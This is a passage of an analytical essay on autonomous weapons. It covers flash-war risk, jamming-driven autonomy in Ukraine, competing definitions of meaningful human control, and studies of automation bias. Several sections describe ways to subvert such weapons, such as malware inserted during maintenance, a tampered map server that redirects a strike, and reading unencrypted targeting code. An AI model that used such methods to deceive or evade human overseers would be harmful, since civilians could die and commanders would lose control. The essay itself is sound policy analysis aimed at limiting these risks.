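Using different software reduces the danger of losing every weapon at once. If the army divided its 100 weapons among four independently written programs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a fault, an average of one weapon would still fail. The chance of losing all 100 would fall to one in 100 million, but the chance of losing at least 25 would rise from 1 per cent to nearly 4. Four programs also cost more to maintain, and in RAND's experiment with spare models, splitting the training data left each model weaker. In her paper for UNIDIR, the United Nations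 disarmament research institute, Vignard says that different software limits the spread of a flaw but makes it harder for weapons to work together.

### Flash wars

Scharre also considers what might happen when the autonomous weapons of two countries meet. Automated trading offers a comparison. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. American regulators first blamed one large automated sale. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, so some of the programs may have been responding to deliberate deception. Stock exchanges now suspend trading when prices drop too fast, but no one has a similar power to suspend a war.

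In a "flash war", autonomous weapons would return each other's fire, escalating the fighting before commanders understood what had started it. Vignard adds that an attacker could trigger one deliberately through a cyber operation. A related danger is that an armed autonomous drone patrolling a border during a crisis could fire at a target that would be lawful in wartime, in which case a program would in effect have started the fighting.

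The evidence for flash wars is an imperfect analogy to automated trading. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, whereas munitions have to fly to their targets and soon run out. Political leaders would also have some time to decide whether to continue. A short, unintended exchange of fire seems much more likely than an entire war. But in a crisis between nuclear powers, a short exchange could lead leaders to choose war.

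### What autonomy adds

Vignard separates the weaknesses that all computerised weapons share from those that are unique to autonomous weapons, or especially acute in them. She counts copied software flaws, tampered components and jamming as shared. Among the special ones are the following:

- Operators cannot tell whether a weapon that is out of contact still works properly.
- A weapon that stays out for a long time gives an enemy longer to find and use a flaw, and its owners may have no way to repair it remotely.
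- People may be unable to follow how the weapon reached a decision, or to step in quickly enough.
- Operators who are used to surprising behaviour lose a warning sign. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that astonished experts. A crew accustomed to odd but successful choices might not suspect an intruder.

Vignard also includes attacks on machine learning, but these are less specific to autonomous weapons than the rest because, as she notes, an enemy could also use them against the decision-support software that analysts rely on.

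Copied flaws are central to Scharre's argument, but they also appear on her list of shared weaknesses. Both writers are right. The same bug can affect 100 weapons of any kind, but if a person must approve each strike, the weapons only propose wrong strikes at first. A crew that notices the mistake after three proposals can stop the other 97. Autonomy increases the number of wrong strikes that can happen before anyone intervenes.

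### The case for the other side

Every modern weapon has software, so a general objection to hackable weapons would rule out nearly all of a modern arsenal. This is a good answer to Klincewicz, but it works less well against Scharre, who explained in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* that some weapons are harder to hijack than others. An intruder might ground a piloted fighter but would struggle to take control from the pilot inside. To steal a remotely piloted aircraft, the intruder has to reproduce its controls and fly it. To hijack an autonomous weapon, the intruder might only need to change its high-level instructions, because the weapon would carry them out itself.

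People can be corrupted too. Spies bribe and blackmail soldiers, and false intelligence has led well-meaning crews to kill civilians. Scharre answers that an enemy would have to corrupt many people separately, but this protection is weaker than he suggests, because one false marker on a shared map can mislead a hundred operators at once. Variety among operators helps when they have different sources of information, or at least different reasons to be suspicious.

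The most serious reply is that an autonomous weapon can operate without a radio link, which an enemy could jam or use to send commands. Klincewicz accepts that a sealed weapon would be hard to hijack, but he thinks it would be like an artillery shell, useful mainly in predictable places such as deserts and open water. Scharre calls it a strange choice to make a weapon fully autonomous for fear of hackers. An enemy could still infect the weapon with malware during maintenance, and its owners would have given up the means to stop it.

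Whether sealing weapons reduces wrong strikes depends on how quickly people notice an attack. Suppose an enemy has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting a fleet of 100 weapons that keep their links, and the crew stops the fleet after five wrong strikes. The expected number of wrong strikes is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Now suppose that sealing the weapons makes corruption ten times less likely, but nobody can then stop them, and each makes one wrong strike. The expected number is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, twice as many. On these invented figures, sealing is better only if the crew would let more than ten wrong strikes pass before reacting. American testers sometimes spent weeks inside a system without anyone noticing, so a crew could plausibly react that late.

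Designers can also choose something between a full link and none. A munition could accept only one message, a digitally signed order to stop, so an enemy who forged it could only stop the attack. Jamming could still block the order, so designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets that people have already approved, "fail-dangerous" if it may also defend itself with force, and "fail-deadly" if it goes on to choose new targets.

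### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how strongly jamming pushes armies towards weapons that don't need a communications link. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate of attack drones at around 10 to 20 per cent when flown manually and around 70 to 80 per cent when they steer themselves. A unit may therefore need only one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine. These figures come from people who use or sell the equipment, not from a controlled comparison, but even half the reported gain would give armies a strong reason to adopt self-steering drones.

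Adoption of AI guidance began slowly. Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among short-range attack drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing models in 2026. A pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

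NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one drone model, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew the drone by hand, selected an old car on the video screen and saw a red flash when the drone locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the drone began its final approach on its own, which can cover the last 500 metres. Because a person chose the car, American policy would class this as a semi-autonomous weapon. Jamming the pilot's link to the drone in those last seconds would no longer save the target, though it could stop the pilot from calling off the attack.

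So jamming has mainly driven armies to automate the last part of the flight, and has done less to make them hand over the choice of target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both sides struggled with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. One Russian Lancet, for example, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved away at the last moment. A fibre-optic drone receives the pilot's commands through a thin cable that unrolls behind it. Radio jamming therefore has no effect, and a person stays in control to the end, though the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

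Russia appears to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to the station and that it then chose its own target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building. In Klincewicz's terms, it had a representation of propane tanks but nothing that made the people nearby relevant.

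This account comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that the lack of control antennas would not prove much by itself, since the drone could have followed a programmed route. The stronger evidence is code on a recovered computer module, which showed which kinds of objects the system had been trained to attack.

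*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read that code because the Russians had not encrypted it. An enemy can therefore still learn from a weapon how to deceive it, even if the weapon has no radio link. According to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*, people in Zaporizhzhia have been putting plastic sheets at various angles round the tanks at petrol stations to confuse the drones' cameras. CSIS found that Ukraine encrypts the software on its own drones, which makes it harder to copy and should also make it harder to study.

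### Bans, limits and better security

Complex software has bugs, whether it runs a piloted fighter or an autonomous munition. This justifies better security but nothing more drastic. The remedies are the same for both weapons: signed updates, encrypted software, compartmentalized systems and realistic tests.

Scharre's argument about scale supports limits specific to autonomous weapons. A cap on how many weapons with the same software may be active at once reduces the harm in the worst case. Shorter flights and smaller search areas give an enemy less time to exploit a flaw and put fewer wrong targets within reach. A weapon should also accept as few kinds of message as possible, keep a protected way for people to stop it, and choose no new targets after losing contact. These limits make the weapons less effective, since an enemy could protect its launchers by jamming the munitions sent to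 look for them.

Armies have selfish reasons to adopt some of these limits. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which argues for a ban, observes that the risk of weapons rapidly attacking their own side already encourages militaries to keep people involved in decisions to use force. International rules are more necessary where the harm would fall on others, such as when a fault kills civilians or starts a war. A country that fears defeat may also accept risks that a more secure country would refuse.

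Hacking alone does not justify a ban on every autonomous weapon. To justify a total ban on those grounds, supporters would need to show either that no limits on the weapons could keep the damage tolerable or that governments would ignore the limits. The second claim is plausible, because the requirement for human approval may be a software setting that a government can switch off in wartime and that foreign inspectors would never see. But if inspectors could not see that setting, a ban would also be hard to enforce. Supporters also have moral and legal arguments that do not depend on hacking.

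The danger does justify banning a narrower group of weapons, those that roam widely in large numbers, keep choosing new targets after losing contact, and cannot be recalled. The case for a ban is strongest for peacetime patrols between hostile states, where one fault shared by many weapons could start a war. The military loss would probably be modest. Scharre doubts that armies need fully autonomous weapons for attack, even where an enemy disrupts communications. A person in a nearby vehicle could often approve targets over a short-range link that is hard to jam.

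## What must a person be able to do to be in control of a weapon?

An operator who approves each strike may still not control the weapon, even with a working button, a screen and perhaps a few minutes to think. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person has no meaningful control over the weapon because they know nothing about the target or the consequences.

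Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for what this person lacks. Lawyers, philosophers and military researchers have since tried to define it.

### Accurate information and time to intervene

Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not supply the missing control. The organisation's managing partner, Richard Moyes, worked out what would supply it with the political scientist Heather Roff. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list four elements:

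- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and it fails gracefully when it breaks.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and a person or another system can intervene in time.
- People answer for the result, including those who built the weapon or supplied the information.

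The operator of the battery of loitering munitions would therefore need to know which objects the target profile matches, how far the blast reaches and whether civilians live nearby. This knowledge goes out of date, so a commander who knows who is in the valley at noon knows less by three o'clock. Article 36 concludes that, in surroundings of equal complexity, a larger search area and a longer flight always mean less control. A wide stretch of sea may still be easier to know than a small patch of land, because it can be less complex.

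Both papers apply the requirement to each individual attack. The law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target and to call off the attack if circumstances change. On this view, a munition may not move from one attack to the next without a new human decision. But one attack can include several targets, and the law does not fix how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as an attack. If a week of searching across a province counted as one attack, a single human decision would cover everything the weapons struck that week.

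They treat control as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough, which they regard as a political choice.

### Starting from the weapons armies already use

Horowitz and Scharre began by asking how people control weapons today. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see may have only seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles while a person supervises. Horowitz and Scharre think that people meaningfully control the weapons in both cases, and they identify three components of that control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions. Second, operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors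 have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

On this account, a trained crew that understands how a missile behaves can control its use even if nobody can stop it after launch. The necessary knowledge can also be divided among several people. A pilot may rely on the officers who chose the target, and each person is responsible for their own part.

A weakness of this method is that a standard based on current practice can hardly find fault with that practice. Horowitz and Scharre reply that states will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they use without controversy. They are probably right about the diplomacy, but the weakness remains. In a statement to the Geneva talks, their own think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), was careful to offer the components as a description of how people control existing weapons, and took no position on whether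 states should adopt the concept.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take their idea of control from philosophical work on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise a strong reason to help an injured stranger in the street but be unable to go outside. A victim of brainwashing does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

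Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For the facts, they borrow a test that the philosopher Robert Nozick devised for knowledge. Let P be the statement "there is a launcher at this spot". The system tracks P if both of these hold across a reasonable range of circumstances:

- If P were false, the system would not report a launcher.
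- If P were true, the system would report one.

Tracking requires more than being right so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The researchers who built it had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. A weapon must also track the commander's reasons, so if children arrive at the target and the commander would want to spare them, the weapon's behaviour has to change.

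Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

The theory does not require an operator to be present at the moment of attack. It also allows that a weapon used to commit a war crime can be under meaningful control. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and uses it anyway, the weapon is responding to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

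### Control spread across an organisation

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof doubts that the operator is the right person to examine. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. In a related post, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain.

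Before take-off, other people identify the compound, estimate the harm to civilians, recommend the weapons and check whether the strike is lawful. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the bombs can reach the target, and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it. The pilot will probably never see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or assess the strike's legality. To someone watching only the cockpit, this looks very much like the light bulb example.

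Ekelhof argues that control is distributed over the whole targeting process. On this view, what matters is whether the military organisation controls its critical decisions, and the pilot pressing the button is a small part of that. This is a fair description of how air forces work, and it corrects the habit of looking only at the last person in the chain. But when a dozen people each control part of the process, each may assume that another has done the checking. Roff and Moyes guard against this by insisting that someone at the tactical level, close to the individual attack, must have enough information to judge it. They do not accept a general's approval of the campaign as a substitute.

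### Judgement and control

The United States prefers the term "appropriate human judgment". Judgement is part of deciding, when a person weighs whether a particular attack is lawful and worthwhile in the circumstances. Control connects that decision to what the weapon then does. A person can have one without the other. Someone who taps "approve" by reflex can start and stop the munition but exercises hardly any judgement, as the American delegation quoted earlier pointed out. An artillery officer may think carefully about a target but has no control over the shell once it is fired.

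A state with many guided weapons has reason to prefer the word "judgment" to "control", which can sound like a demand that someone steer the weapon or be able to recall it. That demand would exclude much of a modern arsenal. Roff rejects this reading in *Magnifying human confusion* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2024), arguing that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether a sling or a nuclear missile, and that the control that matters consists of processes and rules. Roff adds that insisting on a human finger on the trigger could favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate weapon that would do less harm.

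"Judgment" also lets commanders decide how much supervision a situation needs, and supporters of "control" object to this freedom. Vignard, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, called "judgment" the more passive word. A government could satisfy a requirement for judgment with a careful decision made long before the attack by someone who had no way of stopping it.

Roff thinks the two phrases mean much the same thing once lawyers spell them out, because both place legal duties on people, not machines. American doctrine already includes "positive control", the assurance that forces will carry out authorised orders, and "negative control", the prevention of unauthorised use. But this doctrine reconciles the phrases by adding control to judgement, so a government that promised only judgement would not have promised either kind of control.

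### Too vague, or too strict?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Its vagueness was partly deliberate. According to Roff, Moyes privately called it a political concept meant to get states to negotiate. Article 36 tells critics that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states said what it required, so arguing about the adjective only delays defining the requirements.

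That was a good reply in 2016, but it gets weaker with each year without a definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that the only international agreement is on the principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, saw little clarity after ten years of debate and complained of "sliding goal posts".

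Defenders reply more convincingly that the law of armed conflict already works with vague standards. Courts ask what a reasonable military commander would have done, and their rulings make the meaning of that standard clearer. But engineers have to choose a number of minutes or square kilometres before any court has ruled. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* offers them a more usable test, based on time, geography and discernment.

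Other critics find the concept redundant. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, notes that the law already obliges commanders to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, so a requirement to do so adds nothing. This is true of the information but does not address the week-long attack, where a commander could comply with every existing rule by applying the rules once to one enormous attack. A limit on the size of an attack would be a new requirement.

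The objection that older weapons would fail the test is valid for some versions of it. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked full awareness of what they were hitting since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Because almost no one in history has met this standard, it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

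Article 36 sets a less demanding standard. It accepts that commanders never achieve complete predictability, and it ties the need for intervention to how long the weapon operates. A stone from a sling lands within seconds, roughly where the slinger aimed, so there is little time for anything to change. A Harpy can search for hours, so the power to intervene matters more. A sling can therefore meet this standard even though a Harpy might not.

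### Can a person stay responsible inside the system?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that someone working with AI targeting software is one element in a network of sensors, screens and programs that shapes what they notice and which choices they consider. Schwarz thinks most of the debate about human control of weapons wrongly assumes that a weapon is a neutral tool that a person picks up and uses.

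Schwarz, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, relies on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. To act as a moral agent, a person must see themselves as one, know enough to foresee the likely outcome, and own the process by which they decide. Schwarz describes three pressures on these abilities:

- People working with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic thinking and to trust the machine's answer. The next section weighs the evidence for this.
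- The software represents the world as statistical patterns in past data, so the operator may be unable to tell what a recommendation rests on. An operator who receives a troubling order from a commander can draw on what they know of that person's training and prejudices. They know no such thing about the program. Frequent software updates also make whatever they have learned out of date.
- The machine works faster than a person can deliberate, and its recommendations create a sense of urgency.

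Schwarz concludes that nobody can guarantee the conditions for moral agency in such a system, and that soldiers who work in one may gradually lose the skill of making these decisions. Schwarz still accepts meaningful human control as a useful legal concept because it preserves at least a minimum of human involvement.

Schwarz's argument is persuasive for a crew with ten seconds and a list of recommended targets. It is less persuasive for a crew with ten minutes, a second source of information and permission to say no, and Schwarz does not show that such arrangements are impossible. The argument may also imply that an infantryman in an ambush, who acts quickly and automatically on poor information, has stopped being a moral agent, which we do not usually conclude. There is still a difference, because an army cannot abolish ambushes, but it creates the pressure on the crew by choosing to buy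 the software and run it at that speed.

### Deciding in advance

If people cannot think well at the machine's speed, they could do their thinking beforehand. Commanders already do this when they set rules of engagement. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes formalising this through an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

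A commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow the simulation down for a weapon that acts in milliseconds, so that people could follow each decision, and speed it up for an underwater vehicle that does nothing for days. The commander would then sign a directive that describes the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions and risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for what, and which records the weapon must keep. The directive would govern the weapon when nobody could communicate with it. Devitt calls this command instead of control because the commander directs the weapon without constantly supervising it.

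Devitt acknowledges a good deal of evidence that the model fails to improve the outcomes that matter in medicine, where it takes the form of advance care directives, because illness takes turns that the patient did not foresee. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt suggests that machines may be easier to plan for, since engineers can restrict what they do and patients, unlike machines, can change their minds. But a doctor can at least see when a patient's instructions no longer fit the situation, while a munition that cannot deviate from its directive will carry it out anyway.

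Limits set in advance therefore work better when they forbid actions than when they rely on foreseeing situations. "Do not leave this valley, and land after 30 minutes" remains a sensible order in many situations that its author never imagined, but "Attack any launcher that behaves in the following ways" may not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that following a proper procedure does not give a commander control if the commander does not understand the weapon, including whether an enemy could tamper with its software or take it over.

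### False data and a working button

Suppose a scout reports a launcher in an empty orchard. An intruder in the command post's map server changes the launcher's recorded position to a farmyard four kilometres away, where a long trailer stands under a tarpaulin, and deletes the marker showing that people live there. The munition flies to the farm and finds a shape that matches its target profile. The operator compares the munition's image with the map, thinks for two minutes and approves the strike. The radio link works throughout, and the munition would have aborted the attack immediately if the operator had told it to.

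| Account | Has the operator lost control? | How security comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes; Article 36 | Yes, because the information is false | As an implied condition, since information must be accurate |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Perhaps not, if the weapon was well protected and the operator acted reasonably | As an explicit condition, which engineers meet before the weapon is used |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, because the system no longer responds to the facts | As part of tracking, and as something the commander must understand |
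| Ekelhof | It depends on whether anyone else in the process could have caught the change | As a separate matter |
| Schwarz | Control was already doubtful before the attack | As a separate matter |

Roff and Moyes list accurate information among the requirements for control, and the operator lacked it. The power to intervene, also on their list, is useless to someone who has no reason to use it. Near the end of their paper, however, they ask instead for "sufficient confidence in the information", which the operator had. An intruder tries to keep the operator confident while making the information less accurate, so anyone drafting a rule from this account should keep the word "accurate".

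Horowitz and Scharre's account is less clear about this case. The operator had too little information to ensure that the strike was lawful, but they qualify this requirement with "given what they know", and the strike looked lawful given what this operator knew. They list protection against tampering and cyberattack among the measures that make a weapon controllable, and they count the targeting process and communications links as parts of the weapon system, so an unprotected map server would be a failure of control. If engineers had protected the server well and the enemy still got in, it is unclear whether the account would count that as a failure of control too. The account is largely about when people can fairly be held responsible for their actions, and this operator did nothing wrong.

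Tracking fails most plainly, because the system reported a launcher at the farm when there was none. It would have failed even if the intruder had happened to be right. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank whose usually reliable data feed warns that civilians are in front of a target building. An enemy has secretly falsified the feed, but by coincidence civilians are there. The soldier's belief is true and well founded, but it isn't knowledge, because the soldier would have believed it even if the street had been empty. In the same way, a month of correct strikes would not show that the battery's crew was in control of a map that an intruder could rewrite at will.

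The corrupted system does, however, respond to a human being's reasons, namely the intruder's, and tracking requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can exclude the intruder by saying that the relevant reasons are those of the people entitled to use the weapon, though they leave it to others to settle whose reasons count. American doctrine is more direct, because it defines negative control as preventing unauthorised use, and no commander had authorised the strike on the farm.

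On Ekelhof's account, the operator's ignorance proves little, since the F-16 pilot was just as ignorant. The important fact is that officers approved a strike on a launcher in an orchard and the munition struck a farm. They had controlled the decision properly, but the enemy changed it before it reached the people who carried it out. Although Ekelhof does not discuss hacking, distributed control seems to need secure links more than any other kind, because it consists largely of people relying on each other's messages.

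The case also shows that a person can exercise judgement about using a weapon without being in control of it. The operator deliberated, applied the law to the information on the screen and reached a reasonable conclusion, so a government that had promised only human judgement could say it had kept its promise.

The accounts that treat security as a condition of control are more convincing. If an enemy can edit a map to make an operator choose the target the enemy wants, the operator has no more say over who dies than the person watching the light bulb. But any computer can be broken into, so no weapon could meet a rule that demanded perfect security. Such a rule would repeat the mistake of demanding full awareness. Security has to be a matter of degree, with stricter protection for data that could send a weapon towards civilians.

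A person who loses control of a weapon is not necessarily to blame for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a car crash caused by someone tampering with the brakes, and they trace responsibility to that person, not the driver. Similarly, the intruder is to blame for what happened to the farm. An officer who left the map server with its default password may share the blame, and so may designers who gave the crew no way to check where a map entry came from.

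A limit set in advance could have saved the farm even if no one noticed the intrusion. If the crew had loaded a boundary around the orchard into the munition before the intruder changed the map, and the munition had required a separate digital signature for any new boundary, it would not have flown the four kilometres to the farm.

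## Do human overseers catch errors and deception?

People who review a computer's advice can accept it without enough checking (automation bias) or reject it even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). A rule that a person must approve each strike works only if that person usually avoids both mistakes. Accidents, experiments and recent wars provide some evidence on how often reviewers avoid them, though little of it concerns deliberate deception.

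### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing along a civilian route and sending a civilian transponder code, and the ship's Aegis combat system recorded both facts correctly. But crew members reported a military code and a descending aircraft, and the captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, took it for an attacking fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected.

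*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected a correct identification by the computer. That slightly overstates what the computer did. Aegis had the right altitude and code, but the crew had to work out what they meant. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The case shows that correct data can fail to stop a frightened crew, but not that the crew would have ignored a plain label that read "civilian".

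In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that relied on automated settings by default. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) explains that the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working, and the battery had no link to a wider picture of the airspace. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

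This looks like automation bias, but even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the label against. Neither case shows how often crews catch such errors, because there is no inquiry when an operator corrects a wrong label.

### Three false nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, but staff checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes.

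The following June, displays at American command posts twice indicated missile launches, in numbers that kept changing. A faulty 46-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 in place of zeros. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers became suspicious because the displays at different headquarters disagreed and the sensors again showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov later said he had thought a real attack would not begin with only five missiles and had distrusted the new system. Ground radar had detected no missiles, but it was too early for it to do so. This account comes mainly from interviews he gave years later, in which he admitted he had been far from certain.

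The American officers caught a convincing false alarm because they could check the sensors through a channel the fault had not affected. Petrov had less independent evidence and relied more on whether the attack made sense. In all three cases the false attack looked implausible to the people on duty, whereas the Vincennes crew were expecting an attack. An enemy trying to deceive a crew would choose a lie the crew already half believed, and might also falsify the independent source. The three alarms were accidents, so they do not show how well people would detect deliberate deception.

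### What people miss in experiments

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and supposedly came from an AI program or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice was attributed to AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most.

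Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants got only 53 per cent right in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so it was often reasonable for them to change their answers to follow advice.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, but the advice was right in about half of those trials. The team's statistical model gives rates of 8 and 18 per cent for the trials in which the advice was wrong.

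Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, according to Kahn and colleagues. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer, including, judging by the number of trials, people who had already answered correctly.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference among 558 people in a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. The online group's accuracy in these disagreements fell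 from 65 to 41 per cent, although the robot had warned them that it could be wrong.

The task was not meant to resemble military procedure. Participants also had only a fading memory to check the robot's opinion against, whereas those in the aircraft test could usually compare the picture with a guide. That difference may explain much of the gap. In medical research, too, people defer more when a computer's output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

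Expertise only partly protects overseers from accepting a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

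People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. They caught 82 per cent of figures with wrong digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for a valid figure. An operator might notice a marker in the wrong field but miss that a building is no longer a military target.

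People also run out of time. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants classified objects as hostile or not in two-minute rounds. The results of 18 of the participants fitted a simple model in which each check takes 12 seconds, so a person can check ten objects per round and in effect labels any others at random.

A military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, was more encouraging. Participants often questioned a robot's ethical advice, and none described following it blindly. However, people may not notice how strongly advice influences them, and it is easier to doubt a computer's ethical advice than its interpretation of a blurred image.

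### Measuring what the person adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to decisions shared with a machine. They use entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. If an attack is as likely as not, its entropy is 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the outcome is certain, its entropy is 0. For an attack with probability *p*, the entropy is

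*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Let *Y* be the machine's label and *Z* the final decision to attack or hold fire. The person's share of the decision is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's decision once the label is known. If the operator always follows the label, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the label doesn't help predict the decision at all, the share is 1.

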